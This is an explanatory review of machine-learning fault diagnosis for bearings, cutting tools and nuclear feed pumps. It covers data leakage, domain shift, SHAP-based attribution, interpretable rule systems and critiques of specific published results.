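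A network that scores 100% on the whole dataset has correctly classified even the recordings that older methods struggled with. It may have found signs of damage that those methods missed, or it may have recognised the bearings. Rosa and colleagues' results on unfamiliar bearings support both explanations, for different faults. Their network gave the two 0.014-inch drive-end faults unexpectedly low scores for their true fault type and wrongly gave both high scores for ball damage. But it identified ball faults at the fan end almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.7%, even though standard methods struggled with most ball faults.

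That second result could be a real advance over the envelope spectrum, or it could come from something else the ball-fault recordings share, such as how the engineers assembled the motor. Smith and Randall found that taking the rig apart and reassembling it seemed to affect the diagnosis more than fault size did. The engineers had to do this every time they changed a bearing, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the mounting.

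### Changing the speed, the sensor settings or the machine

A plant may need a model to work at a new speed, with new measuring equipment or on another machine. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik tested six such changes in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2026). They scored the models by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes. Random guessing gives about 0.33 with three equally common classes and 0.25 with four.

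| What changed after training | Classes | Best classical model | Selected neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western: load | 4 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Case Western: fault size, and so the damaged bearings | 3 | 0.401 | 0.512 |
| Case Western: from 12,000 to 48,000 readings per second | 3 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Paderborn: speed, from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute | 4 | 0.491 | 0.537 |
| Paderborn: from artificial to natural damage | 3 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
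| Paderborn: bearings | 4 | 0.355 | 0.326 |

The type of network that scored 1.000 after a change of load scored only 0.245 in a single run with a new fault size. Someone who had seen only the load result would have had no warning of this.

The networks did poorly at a new sampling rate because Knap and colleagues gave them 2,048 readings at a time without converting the recordings to a common rate. At 12,000 readings per second, impacts at 107.4 Hz are about 112 readings apart, but at 48,000 they are about 447 apart. The same fault therefore appeared four times slower in the network's input. An analyst using the envelope spectrum would enter the new rate and get the same peak at 107.4 Hz. The change of speed on the Paderborn rig is similar, because it lowers the expected frequency by 40%. The networks did badly there even though they had trained on the same bearings at the higher speed.

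The last row needs caution because the test used only four bearings, one per class. Published results for Paderborn also conflict. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2016, reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently with a strict separation of bearings. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce such results, and nobody seems to have explained the difference.

Accuracy can fall just as steeply on other equipment. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, compared neural networks with classical methods on seven tasks. With random splits, every model was nearly perfect on five of them. One task was to sort the wear of an electromechanical axis, a motor-driven slide, into five stages from its sound. When the researchers trained models on three axes and tested them on a fourth, accuracy fell almost to chance.

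Some models did cope with changed operating conditions. The best model for judging a hydraulic valve's condition was still 97% accurate when the system's cooler ran at a level absent from the training data. But the best and worst models differed by about 60 percentage points across the two hydraulic tasks. Several models also stayed nearly perfect on Case Western data at a new load, but this is weak evidence that they would work elsewhere, because the bearings were the same.

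### When doubting a 99% score is reasonable

Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, warn that a model may be highly accurate without anyone knowing whether it has learned relevant features. An engineer could turn that worry into an argument about a particular network:

1. In the test data, each bearing has only one label, so anyone who recognises the bearing knows the answer.
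2. The same bearings appear in training and testing.
3. A network that recognises bearings would therefore score about as well as one that recognises damage.
4. The plant's bearings were not in the training data, so only a network that recognises damage will work there.
5. The score is therefore little reason to expect the network to work in the plant.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, makes the third step more exact. The odds that the network recognises damage, after seeing its score, are:

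new odds = old odds × P(score if it recognises damage) / P(score if it recognises bearings)

If both kinds of network would almost certainly reach 99%, the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change. But if the test uses only unfamiliar bearings, a network that recognises damage might have an 80% chance of passing, and one that recognises bearings a 5% chance. The fraction is then 16, and a pass would raise even odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94% that the network recognises damage. These invented percentages illustrate how a lower score on a harder test can be much better evidence than 99% on an easy one.

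The argument depends on how the researchers split the data, and its first two premises are easy to check if the paper describes the split. Both premises are false for a network tested on Ottawa bearings it had not seen in training, so an engineer would be wrong to dismiss its 93.1% score for the same reason. Someone who distrusts every network because it is a black box will be right to doubt the 99% score from a leaky split but may be wrong to doubt the 93.1%.

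Opacity also doesn't cause leakage, since naive Bayes and logistic regression had inflated scores too, and both are far simpler than a neural network. But a person can read the weights of a logistic regression, and in the simulated example would have seen large weights on the measurements that identify the bearings.

### What a stricter test can and cannot reveal

A defender of black boxes can reply that nobody needs an explanation to discover any of this. Hendriks and colleagues changed the data split, and the score collapsed. A stricter test is also easy to run, works on any model and measures how often the model fails, which no explanation can do. This reply seems right for leakage between recordings or bearings.

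But a split can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the test set. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every fault recording contains electrical interference that the healthy recordings lack. A network could detect the interference and pass a test on unfamiliar bearings. The near-perfect result for fan-end ball faults might have a similar cause, and splitting the same data in more ways may never show whether it does. Testing the network on recordings from another rig could help, although a failure there would not show whether the cause was a shortcut or just a different machine.

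It helps to know which features a model used. In the hydraulic task, the best classical model needed only four, which Goodarzi and colleagues traced to the part of the pressure signal where the valve switches. An engineer who knows the system can confirm that this is the right place to look. Feature attribution may allow a similar check on a neural network if it accurately reflects what the network used. Goodarzi and colleagues tried it on their best network for the valve, but they interpreted the result using what they had learned from the classical models. The agreement between the two is less convincing because the researchers already knew which region they hoped to find.

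Knowing that a model relies on a sensible cue does not show how well it works, either. A rule based on the peak at the outer-ring frequency seems sensible, but it would have misdiagnosed the loose lathe bearing described earlier and would miss many of the recordings that Smith and Randall could not diagnose.

A strict split is also harder to arrange in a plant than in a laboratory, because plants usually organise their data by sensor and may not record when a bearing was replaced. Vieira and colleagues suggest testing on sensors the model has not trained on. Since a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, they recommend holding back whole groups of nearby sensors where possible, or entire machines if the model has to work on new machines. These splits require knowing where each recording came from, so they cannot be made with the public dataset from the Swedish paper mill.

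## A bearing-fault network from Siemens: explanations in terms engineers use

An engineer can't tell whether a network has learned to detect damage or to recognise individual bearings without knowing which parts of the signal affect its output. Decker and colleagues, who work at Siemens and LMU Munich, found a way to show this on the envelope spectrum, a plot that vibration analysts already use. Their 2023 paper is an early statement of the idea, which later researchers have criticised and extended.

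The paper relies on feature attribution, the scoring of each input's contribution to an output.

### Dividing a score between two sensors

A common kind of attribution comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. For a model, the members are the inputs and the earnings are the output. The share of input i is:

ψᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

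The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, s of them in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that, if all the inputs are put in random order, exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

Suppose a model gives a pump a fault score based on a vibration sensor and a temperature sensor:

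| Inputs available | Fault score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vibration only | 0.60 |
| Temperature only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Vibration raises the score by 0.50 if it is added first and by 0.60 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Temperature raises the score by 0.20 or 0.30, for an average of 0.25. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with both sensors and the score with neither.

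Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) fills each gap with values from other recordings and averages the resulting outputs (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *CS-SHAP*). This can produce combinations of values that never occur on a real machine, such as a hot bearing on a shaft that has been standing still. The number of sets of inputs also doubles with every extra input, so for models with many inputs, programs only estimate the SHAP values.

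### Why scores on raw readings tell an analyst little

The Siemens networks take 16,000 readings at a time, covering a quarter of a second, so an attribution produces 16,000 scores. A fault at 107.4 Hz would cause about 27 impacts in that time, some 600 readings apart. Even a perfect attribution might only mark when the impacts happened, and the analyst would still have to work out how often they repeat. Decker and colleagues show the scores from two attribution methods for a fault that a network detected correctly, and it is hard to see any pattern in either.

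They solved this by changing the inputs without changing the network:

1. Split the vibration signal into its envelope and its phase, which is the position within each rapid swing. Multiplying the envelope by the cosine of the phase gives back the original signal.
2. Convert the envelope into its spectrum and store the phase.
3. Put the reverse conversion in front of the trained network. The combined model takes an envelope spectrum, rebuilds the vibration signal and passes it to the network, which gives the same output as before.
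4. Run the attribution on the combined model, so that the scores belong to frequencies in the envelope spectrum.

The combined model is f(F⁻¹(z) cos r), where f is the network, z is the envelope spectrum, r is the stored phase, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns a spectrum back into a signal. The network doesn't need retraining. For one real outer-ring fault, the new plot had a spike at the outer-ring fault frequency (BPFO), where an expert would look. A different network missed the fault, and its plot highlighted several unrelated peaks.

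To compare whole networks, Decker and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that falls on the BPFO and ten of its multiples, allowing 2% either side for slip. If the absolute scores add up to 3 in those bands and 10 across the whole spectrum, the share is 30%. For a BPFO near 100 Hz, the bands cover less than 1% of a spectrum that runs to 32,000 Hz, so even a share of a few per cent would exceed that of an even spread. A second measure compares the squared scores inside and outside the bands, in decibels, and is negative when the total outside is larger.

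A quarter of a second of signal can only separate frequencies at least about 4 Hz apart. The loose lathe bearing described earlier had a peak about 1 Hz from where outer-ring damage would have produced one. Both peaks would fall on the same point of this plot, so a spike at the BPFO would not rule out looseness.

### What the Siemens networks relied on

The recordings came from Paderborn University's test rig and cover six undamaged bearings, six with artificial outer-ring damage and five whose outer rings had worn out in accelerated lifetime tests. Decker and colleagues trained three types of network on healthy and artificially damaged bearings at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks on the real damage, and again at 900 revolutions per minute. For comparison they used an envelope rule like the one in the earlier example, with a limit on the share of energy at the BPFO and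 its multiples. The table gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

| Model | Training data | Real damage | Real damage at 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.2 / 99.9 | 98.8 / 95.6 | 99.4 / 58.1 |
| LSTM network | 99.5 / 99.3 | 99.1 / 81.4 | 99.6 / 52.4 |
| Fully connected network | 98.0 / 99.6 | 95.8 / 63.9 | 48.7 / 46.2 |
| Envelope rule | 94.9 / 81.5 | 70.1 / 75.1 | 65.7 / 84.4 |

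(A convolutional network applies the same small filters all along the signal, an LSTM reads the signal in sequence, and a fully connected network links every reading to every unit of its first layer.)

Neither approach was clearly better at the lower speed, where about 1,380 of the 3,070 signals came from damaged bearings. The convolutional network found roughly 800 of these with about five false alarms, while the rule found nearly 1,170 with about 610 false alarms. The rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers used the correct answers to choose its limit separately for each dataset. Decker and colleagues don't describe keeping any of the six healthy bearings out of training, so the networks may have had an unfair advantage too, with some of their high precision coming from recognising those bearings.

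The attribution results rank the three networks in the same order as the results on real damage. On faults that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network had the highest share of attribution at the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Four attribution methods supported this ranking. Decker and colleagues conclude that such scores can help a plant choose between networks and anticipate how well they will perform under new conditions. That is plausible, but with only three networks the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

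The scores also did little to reveal the most serious failure. At 900 revolutions per minute, the convolutional network and the LSTM missed 42% and 48% of the faults, even though they still relied more on the fault frequencies than the fully connected network did. The researchers calculated the scores only for signals that a network had classified as faulty, so the analysis excluded the missed faults.

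All three networks relied much less on those frequencies for faults that the rule could not detect. Decker and colleagues infer that the networks use other signs of damage. But these signals came from the training data, so the networks might instead have recognised the bearings. The attribution does not show what the networks used in place of those frequencies.

### What the envelope spectrum leaves out

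The Siemens method holds the phase fixed, and the phase contains the pitch of the ringing after each impact, so the envelope plot could not show whether a network identified a motor by that pitch. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations based only on the repetition rate, or only on the ringing, may be partial or even misleading, because different faults can share one or the other.

CS-SHAP maps the signal by frequency and by how often the energy at each frequency rises and falls, which it measures from the spectra of short, successive pieces of the signal. Two faults that both produce impacts at 107 Hz, but ring at 2,600 Hz and 5,000 Hz respectively, would appear at different points on the map. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) offers a faster way to estimate Shapley scores. On Case Western data, two of the methods it compares performed poorly in the envelope domain for healthy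 bearings and ball faults, whose signals have no strong repeating feature.

Siemens researchers also tried explaining networks through a concept instead of individual frequencies. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023), they simulated 200 signals with impacts at the correct fault frequency and 200 with impacts at random rates. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using the activity in the network's next-to-last layer. The classifier gave them a direction in that layer representing "impacts at the right rate". They then checked how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the correct fault on real fault recordings.

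The method needs the simple classifier to separate the groups well, which it did consistently for only two of the five network types, DenseNet and ResNet. On recordings of realistic Paderborn damage, about 80% of DenseNet's outer-ring predictions responded to the concept, but far fewer of its inner-ring predictions did. DenseNet correctly identified 89% of outer-ring signals but 60% of inner-ring signals, so the low response pointed to a real weakness. On artificial damage, however, both networks relied mostly on patterns other than the concept.

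The two networks were almost equally accurate on Case Western data. Decker and colleagues preferred DenseNet because it responded more strongly to the fault frequency, but they did not test that choice on unfamiliar bearings.

### Testing an explanation by removing inputs

To test whether an attribution is faithful, one can remove the inputs it marks as important and see whether the network's output changes. The Siemens conversion makes this possible for envelope frequencies:

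1. Delete the highest-scoring frequencies from the envelope spectrum, rebuild the vibration signal and run the network again.
2. Restore them, delete the same number of equally tall peaks with low attribution scores, and run it once more.
3. Compare the two changes, over many recordings.

Suppose the original fault score is 0.97. If the first deletion lowers it to 0.35 and the other lowers it only to 0.95, the attribution has identified something the network uses. If both deletions lower it equally, the explanation has failed, even if the plot looks sensible.

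Removing one input at a time can mislead when inputs duplicate each other. For example, a model might give a score of 1 if either of two identical sensors detects a fault and 0 otherwise. When both detect a fault, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing one leaves the score at 1, and it drops only when both are removed. The BPFO and its multiples could also duplicate each other, so the test should remove them together as well as separately.

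The altered signal may also be unlike any real vibration, so the network could be reacting to the alteration itself rather than to the loss of what was removed. The test is also partly circular for attribution methods that already work by removing inputs. These problems make passing the test less conclusive, but running it is still better than having no test. Decker and colleagues report no removal test. They instead compared four attribution methods, but methods can agree because they share a limitation, such as the fixed phase.

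Their paper is typical of a field that has not settled how to judge explanations. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026) review the methods in use and include how to evaluate the quality of explanations among the open research questions. They find that SHAP and feature-importance methods dominate. One feature-importance method shuffles an input's values between test recordings and measures how much the model's error grows, which is a removal test averaged over the dataset.

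The review finds less use of LIME, which creates altered copies of one recording and fits a simple model to the black box's outputs on those copies. In an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, LIME and a random forest's built-in importance scores ranked the inputs differently. Both rankings could be right, because LIME describes a single case while the built-in scores describe the whole dataset.

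### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks better explanations are the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues as follows:

1. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box.
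2. Any explanation worth having therefore differs from the black box somewhere.
3. The user generally cannot tell whether the case at hand is one where they differ.
4. So the user cannot fully trust the explanation, or the black box on the strength of it.

A second model can match all of a black box's predictions and still explain them wrongly, because it may use different inputs that are correlated with the ones the black box uses. An explanation that only marks important regions also leaves out how the model uses them. Rudin shows an image classifier for which the evidence for a husky looks almost the same as the evidence for a flute. An engineer could check a bearing network the same way by plotting its attributions for both "outer ring" and "inner ring". If both plots highlight 107 Hz, that peak does not explain why the network chose one fault over the other.

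The argument applies most directly to LIME, which builds a second model. SHAP runs the original network, so its scores are accurate apart from estimation error, but they measure only how the output changes on average when other values replace an input. An engineer can easily mistake them for a description of how the network produces its output.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it.

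Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that readable designs restrict the model. Chen and colleagues say such restrictions make networks less flexible and can reduce performance, whereas a post-hoc method leaves a trained network unchanged. Maged and colleagues note that fault-detection researchers more often choose post-hoc methods, which suggests that they put performance first.

The Siemens results partly support this reply. On real damage at the training speed, the convolutional network had far higher precision and recall than the envelope rule. Rudin's claim is also strongest for data that already consist of meaningful measurements, which raw vibration readings do not. But a single threshold is a weak baseline, and a better readable model might have closed much of the gap. In the tests on unfamiliar bearings described earlier, neither networks nor engineering measurements performed best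 on every dataset, so a plant would have to compare them on its own machines.

Bearings differ from many of Rudin's examples because an analyst can check the evidence independently. If an explanation highlights the BPFO, the analyst can look for a peak at that frequency in the recording, and a clear peak supports the diagnosis whether or not the network used it. An unfaithful explanation would still mislead the analyst about how the network will behave next time. A network could add the most for faults with no visible peak, but there the analyst has nothing familiar to check, so the case for trusting the network rests mainly on how well it has performed on similar machines it wasn't trained on.

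### Turning SHAP values into sentences

SHAP plots are hard to read for people who don't work with machine learning. *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2022 paper by Amin, Brown and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde, uses fixed rules to turn them into text. For each input, a program checks whether the SHAP value is positive or negative and whether the reading is above or below its average. For a gas turbine, the program turns an air temperature of 11.37 degrees into a statement that the temperature is low and raises the predicted power output.

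The researchers applied this to pumps at a nuclear power station. They used flow, pressure and earlier readings to predict the position of a thrust bearing, which shifts as the pump wears. They present the sentences as easier to understand but did not test them on users. They also acknowledge that SHAP cannot link the correlations it finds to physical causes.

For the pumps, they explained a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. It had outperformed two more complex models, which fits Rudin's point. Amin's doctoral thesis, *Bridging the Gap* (2026), develops the method further and argues that such a simple model is still worth explaining because coefficients alone lack the operational context engineers need.

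The coefficients would also have been a good way to check the written interpretation of the SHAP values. In a linear regression, an input's SHAP value is normally its coefficient times the difference between its reading and the average. With a coefficient of 0.9, an average of 10 and a reading of 8, the SHAP value is −1.8. The reading lowers the prediction because it is below average, and a higher reading would raise it. The thesis first says, correctly for a positive coefficient, that a higher previous bearing position raises the prediction. It then says that a negative SHAP value for the same input means a higher position lowers the prediction. These statements can't both be true of the same linear regression, and an engineer who relied on the wrong one would expect the prediction to change in the wrong direction.

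No domain experts were available to judge the explanations, so Amin compared them with the pump affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power. A program coloured each operating point red if its SHAP values summed to more than zero and green if they summed to less. It then coloured the points again by whether the change in power was above or below average. The two colours matched in 71.2% of cases.

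This does not test the explanations. SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as in the two-sensor example, so the colour depends only on whether the model predicted more wear than usual. A method that divided the same total among the wrong inputs would also have scored 71.2%. Even a proper comparison with engineering knowledge would test only whether the explanation is sensible, and a sensible explanation can still misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

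Amin preferred SHAP partly because LIME gave different rankings when rerun on the same case. *Machine learning explanations by design* (2023), an earlier Strathclyde paper on pump degradation, also recommends that engineers learn the limits of these tools before choosing one. Repeatability is useful, but a repeatable explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its result.

### A language model that writes from an evidence record

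*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does check its text systematically. The system uses vibration to sort the wear of computer-controlled cutting tools into three stages. A neural network picks the stage from ten measurements taken over seven successive cuts. The program then replaces each measurement with its average and records how much the network's score for the chosen stage changes.

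These changes go into an evidence record, together with recent trends, the network's confidence and the prediction of a separate random forest. If the network's confidence is below 0.85 or the two classifiers disagree, the program flags the case for human review. It also selects the recommended action. A large language model then writes the report, with instructions to use only the evidence in the record.

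A script compared every number and factual statement in the reports with the record. Of 552 reports, 550 passed, and the script could not read the format of the other two. When the language model received only the predicted stage and the confidence, 228 of the 349 readable reports made unsupported claims about measurements or trends. When it received the full record without detailed instructions, none of its reports passed every check.

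Chen and colleagues call the successful reports "fully faithful", but they mean only that the reports match the record. The record comes from direct tests on the network, so it is better grounded than a language model's guess. However, those tests remove only one measurement at a time, and the researchers warn that correlated measurements can get opposite signs without having opposite physical effects. They did not test whether removing the top measurements together would change the network's diagnosis.

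Engineers who rated the reports preferred them to text from fixed templates, although a template that grouped the evidence sensibly achieved most of the improvement.

One report concerned a slightly worn tool that the network classified correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.55. The most influential measurement was the average vibration along one axis, which counted against that classification, while the average along another axis counted in favour. The average of an accelerometer signal mostly reflects sensor offset and slow drift. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may be using it partly to track cutting time, because drift builds up as cutting continues. The report could describe that influence accurately, but an operator would learn little from the measurement about the state of the cutting edge.

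This may partly explain why the network did badly on new tools. Its macro-F1 was 98.38% when the training and test cuts came from the same three tools, but 55.91% when the researchers held one tool back for testing. The review flag caught nine of the network's ten errors in the easier test, but the researchers don't report this count for the harder one.

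## Boiler feed pumps at a British nuclear plant: rules written with the engineers

Rudin advised making the model readable from the start. Researchers at the University of Strathclyde, where Amin and colleagues turned SHAP values for nuclear pumps into sentences, took this approach with the boiler feed pumps of a British nuclear power station. *Capturing Symbolic Expert Knowledge for the Development of Industrial Fault Detection Systems* (Young, West and colleagues, 2022) describes a system made of rules that engineers can open and edit in a spreadsheet.

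Boiler feed pumps move water from the condenser into the boiler, where it becomes the steam that drives the turbines. If they fail, the station loses some or all of its output. *Improved Explicability for Pump Diagnostics in Nuclear Power Plants* (Young, West and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the project, reports that the operator replaced each pump after a fixed time. A pump could therefore go for overhaul with little wear, or break down before its replacement was due. Analysts checked the sensor data by hand against a set diagnostic procedure, which took a lot of time.

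### Why the researchers avoided black boxes

Young and colleagues accept in their 2019 paper that machine learning could give results similar to the analysts' in a fraction of the time. They still rejected it for two reasons. Repairing, replacing or stopping one of these machines is expensive, so decision-makers often need supporting evidence. The nuclear industry also relies on safety cases, which the researchers say black-box techniques cannot currently support.

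*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out what a safety case should contain. It defines one as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The plant's operator writes and owns the safety case. For example, the operator might claim that the reactor stays safe if a feed pump fails, argue that backup pumps would take over, and give as evidence tests showing that they start in time.

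The two reasons call for different evidence. A manager deciding whether to stop a pump wants to know what that particular diagnosis is based on, while a safety case must cover how the whole system can fail and the consequences. Readable rules help the manager a great deal but provide only part of the evidence a safety case needs.

### Getting numbers out of busy engineers

A rule-based expert system stores what experts know as IF-THEN rules, separately from the current facts about the machine. A program called an inference engine compares the rules with the facts and can add its conclusions to the facts, so that one rule's result can trigger another rule. The system shows the user which rule applied and which facts satisfied it. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this explanation can't misdescribe the model, because the rule shown is the one that produced the verdict.

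Knowledge elicitation takes the most work. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, an early paper on the problem, Bloomfield says it typically takes months of intensive effort.

The pump manufacturer had supplied a table of 37 faults and the trends that each should cause in 10 data streams covering pressure, temperature, speed, vibration and flow. But an entry might list a fall in pressure without giving its size or speed, so the analysts used their own judgement. Young and colleagues note that such judgements vary with experience, rules of thumb and training, and that the right numbers depend on the type, age and use of the machine.

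Their method reduces the engineers' task to filling in a form:

1. Everyone agrees to describe signals with four symbols: stable, rising, falling and fluctuating.
2. In a first structured interview, the engineers list the faults, the data streams that reveal each one and the symbol expected in each stream. They can add comments, such as the physical reason for a trend.
3. The researchers build a prototype with placeholder numbers.
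4. In a second interview, the engineers supply the real numbers. For a rise or fall, these are the minimum change, the period over which it happens and the tolerance on both. For stable and fluctuating signals, they are an upper and a lower limit.

The researchers started with a questionnaire because, according to the 2019 paper, the engineers had too little time for interviews. This spread the work over several weeks. The questionnaire asked how large each change was, how long it took and in what order the changes came. A fault with three trends needs nine answers, so 37 such faults would need 333. The 2022 paper reports that the researchers obtained the missing numbers in meetings with the engineers, following the steps above. It says the method minimised the time required from the experts but doesn't say how many hours they spent.

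### From a pressure reading to a verdict

Suppose the engineers have given this invented rule for a blocked inlet strainer, the filter in front of the pump:

- IF the suction pressure is falling, by a factor of more than 1.05 in an hour
- AND the flow is fluctuating outside 490 to 510 litres per second
- AND the bearing temperature is stable between 58 and 62 °C
- THEN report a blocked inlet strainer.

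The software cuts each data stream into one-hour segments and gives each segment a symbol, a step called signal-to-symbol transformation. If F is the average of the first tenth of the readings, L is the average of the last tenth, and y is the required factor, the signal is rising when L > yF and falling when F > yL. The 2022 paper's text swaps these two tests, which would label every fall a rise. A signal is fluctuating if more than half its readings lie outside the limits, and stable if fewer than half do.

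With one reading a minute, there are 60 readings between noon and one o'clock, and F and L each average six of them.

| Data stream | Readings | Test | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction pressure | F = 8.0 bar, L = 7.4 bar | 8.0/7.4 = 1.08, above 1.05 | Falling |
| Flow | 36 of 60 outside the limits, F and L both about 500 | 60%, above half | Fluctuating |
| Bearing temperature | 3 of 60 outside the limits, F and L both about 60 | 5%, below half | Stable |

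All three conditions hold, so the system reports a blocked strainer. If the suction pressure had ended at 7.7 bar, the ratio would have been 1.04 and the system would not have reported a fault. An engineer who disagrees with that result can see that the pressure condition failed, and by how little, and can lower the threshold from 1.05 to 1.03.

The real system lists each possible fault with its date. The analyst can open an entry, see a chart of every data stream used in the diagnosis and check that the software chose the right symbols. A sample message in the 2019 paper reports a failing bearing, gives the size of three pressure drops and includes a comment from the experts that this is the standard response in the operating manual. The analyst can learn from the comment where the rule came from, but not why a failing bearing would lower those pressures.

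The researchers kept the rules in an Excel file so that engineers could view and correct them. In the version described in 2022, changes lasted only for the current session. Young and colleagues say that permanent changes would first need testing on historical data. This seems wise because an engineer who lowers a limit to catch one missed fault may also cause more false alarms.

They also say that the visible spreadsheet makes the system more acceptable to its users. That is plausible, but the paper reports no surveys, interviews or usage counts to support it. It also doesn't report whether analysts followed the system's advice or diagnosed more faults correctly with it.

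### Eight hours against 30 seconds

Young and colleagues also tried using a program to find rules, which would reduce the need for experts. They tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a real chemical plant with 52 data streams and 20 standard faults.

The program first converts every segment of every stream into a symbol and its size. Principal component analysis then reduces the resulting 200 or so numbers per segment to two, keeping as much of the variation as possible, so that each segment can be plotted as a point. A clustering method called DBSCAN groups nearby points. For each group that a user selects, the program turns the trends its segments share into a rule.

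The plot showed one large group and two small ones. The small groups corresponded to the simulator's Fault 2 and Fault 6. For comparison, the researchers wrote rules for the same two faults by hand and tested both their rules and the program's on the 80% of the data the program had not used.

| Rules | Fault 2 found | Fault 6 found | False alarms | Time to create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 353 of 380 (92.89%) | 350 of 380 (92.11%) | 0 | Under 30 seconds |
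| Manual | 379 of 380 (99.74%) | 380 of 380 (100%) | 0 | About 8 hours |

Young and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but they are recall. They also describe the extra time for the manual rules as a 960% increase. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the manual work took at least 960 times as long. They think that, in general, the time saved makes up for the lower score, but they acknowledge that the 57 missed faults would be a problem in a nuclear plant, where they would rather have more false alarms than miss a fault.

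Both sets of rules are readable, so anyone can look for the cause of the misses. Where the two sets require the same trend but differ on its size, the automatic rule always requires the larger change. For one measurement in the Fault 6 rule, the automatic limit is 0.10 and the manual limit is 0.01. The automatic rule for Fault 2 also has 15 conditions, while the manual rule has 12. Stricter limits and extra conditions both make a rule more likely to miss a real fault, so they probably explain much of the gap.

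The comparison is much weaker evidence about the value of experts, because no expert took part. The researchers made the manual rules themselves by inspecting ten instances of each data stream, so both sets of rules came from the data. The eight hours cover reading charts and don't include any time for interviewing engineers.

The test also covered only two of the 20 faults. The researchers relabelled the other 18 as normal operation before scoring. This makes the absence of false alarms more impressive, since neither rule reacted to a different fault, but it also means that missing those 18 did not lower the scores. If all 20 faults were equally common, the automatic rules would have found about 9% of them and the manual rules about 10%. The two faults were also the ones that stood apart on the plot. Harder ones probably stayed in the large group with normal operation, as Young and colleagues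 suggest.

In a plant, someone would still have to work out what each group means. The researchers matched theirs to Faults 2 and 6 using the simulator's fault labels, but an engineer at a power station would have only the rule, which lists 15 or 20 trends without explaining what causes them. Young and colleagues describe the output as completely explainable because the rule base contains every condition behind a decision. Those conditions explain the calculation, but an engineer may also want to know why a fault would make one measurement fall by 0.63 while another rises by 0.98.

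### What the pump rules can miss

There is no comparable table for the real pumps. *Symbolic representation of knowledge for the development of industrial fault detection systems*, a related paper, and the 2022 paper both report that the system detects various pump faults accurately. But the 2022 paper doesn't report how many real faults the system found or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. The engineers had not yet validated the rules in 2019, and no account of the system in daily use seems to have appeared by late 2026.

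Serious pump faults are rare, which may explain both the choice of rules and the missing figures. Engineers can write a rule for a fault that has never appeared in the plant's recordings, but a network trained on labelled faults cannot easily detect such a fault. Without recorded examples, though, nobody can measure how well the rule works.

Because faults are rare, even a small error rate would make most alarms false, as in the Swedish mills. If the 37 rules together wrongly matched in one hour out of every 1,000, they would raise about nine false alarms a year on a pump that ran continuously, compared with perhaps one real fault.

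Rules can also fail on faults that nobody listed. Ten data streams with four possible symbols each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The 2019 paper points out that 37 rules cover only a small part of these, although many of the rest are physically impossible or normal. The share covered depends on what an empty cell in the manufacturer's table means. If it means the stream must be stable, each rule matches exactly one combination, and a known fault with one unexpected trend goes unreported. If it means the stream doesn't matter, a rule with three conditions matches 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. The system would then miss fewer faults, but it might misidentify a new fault as a known one.

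An engineer could use a computer to run all 1,048,576 combinations through the rules and list every one that gets no verdict or more than one. The software analyses a segment in less than half a second, so this would take about six days. An expert would still have to judge whether the verdicts are right.

Other weaknesses come from the symbols:

- **Slow wear.** A bearing temperature that climbs by 0.05% an hour never comes near a limit of 5% an hour, yet after 30 days it is more than 40% higher. Fixed limits would eventually catch it, but the system would label it fluctuating, which is the wrong trend for a rule that expects a rise.
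- **Changes that straddle two segments.** If a pressure falls steadily from 100 to 88 bar between 12:30 and 13:30, each one-hour segment contains a fall of about 6%, so a rule that requires 10% does not apply.
- **Order.** Some faults may cause the same changes in a different sequence. The questionnaire asked the engineers about this, but the 2019 system did not use their answers.

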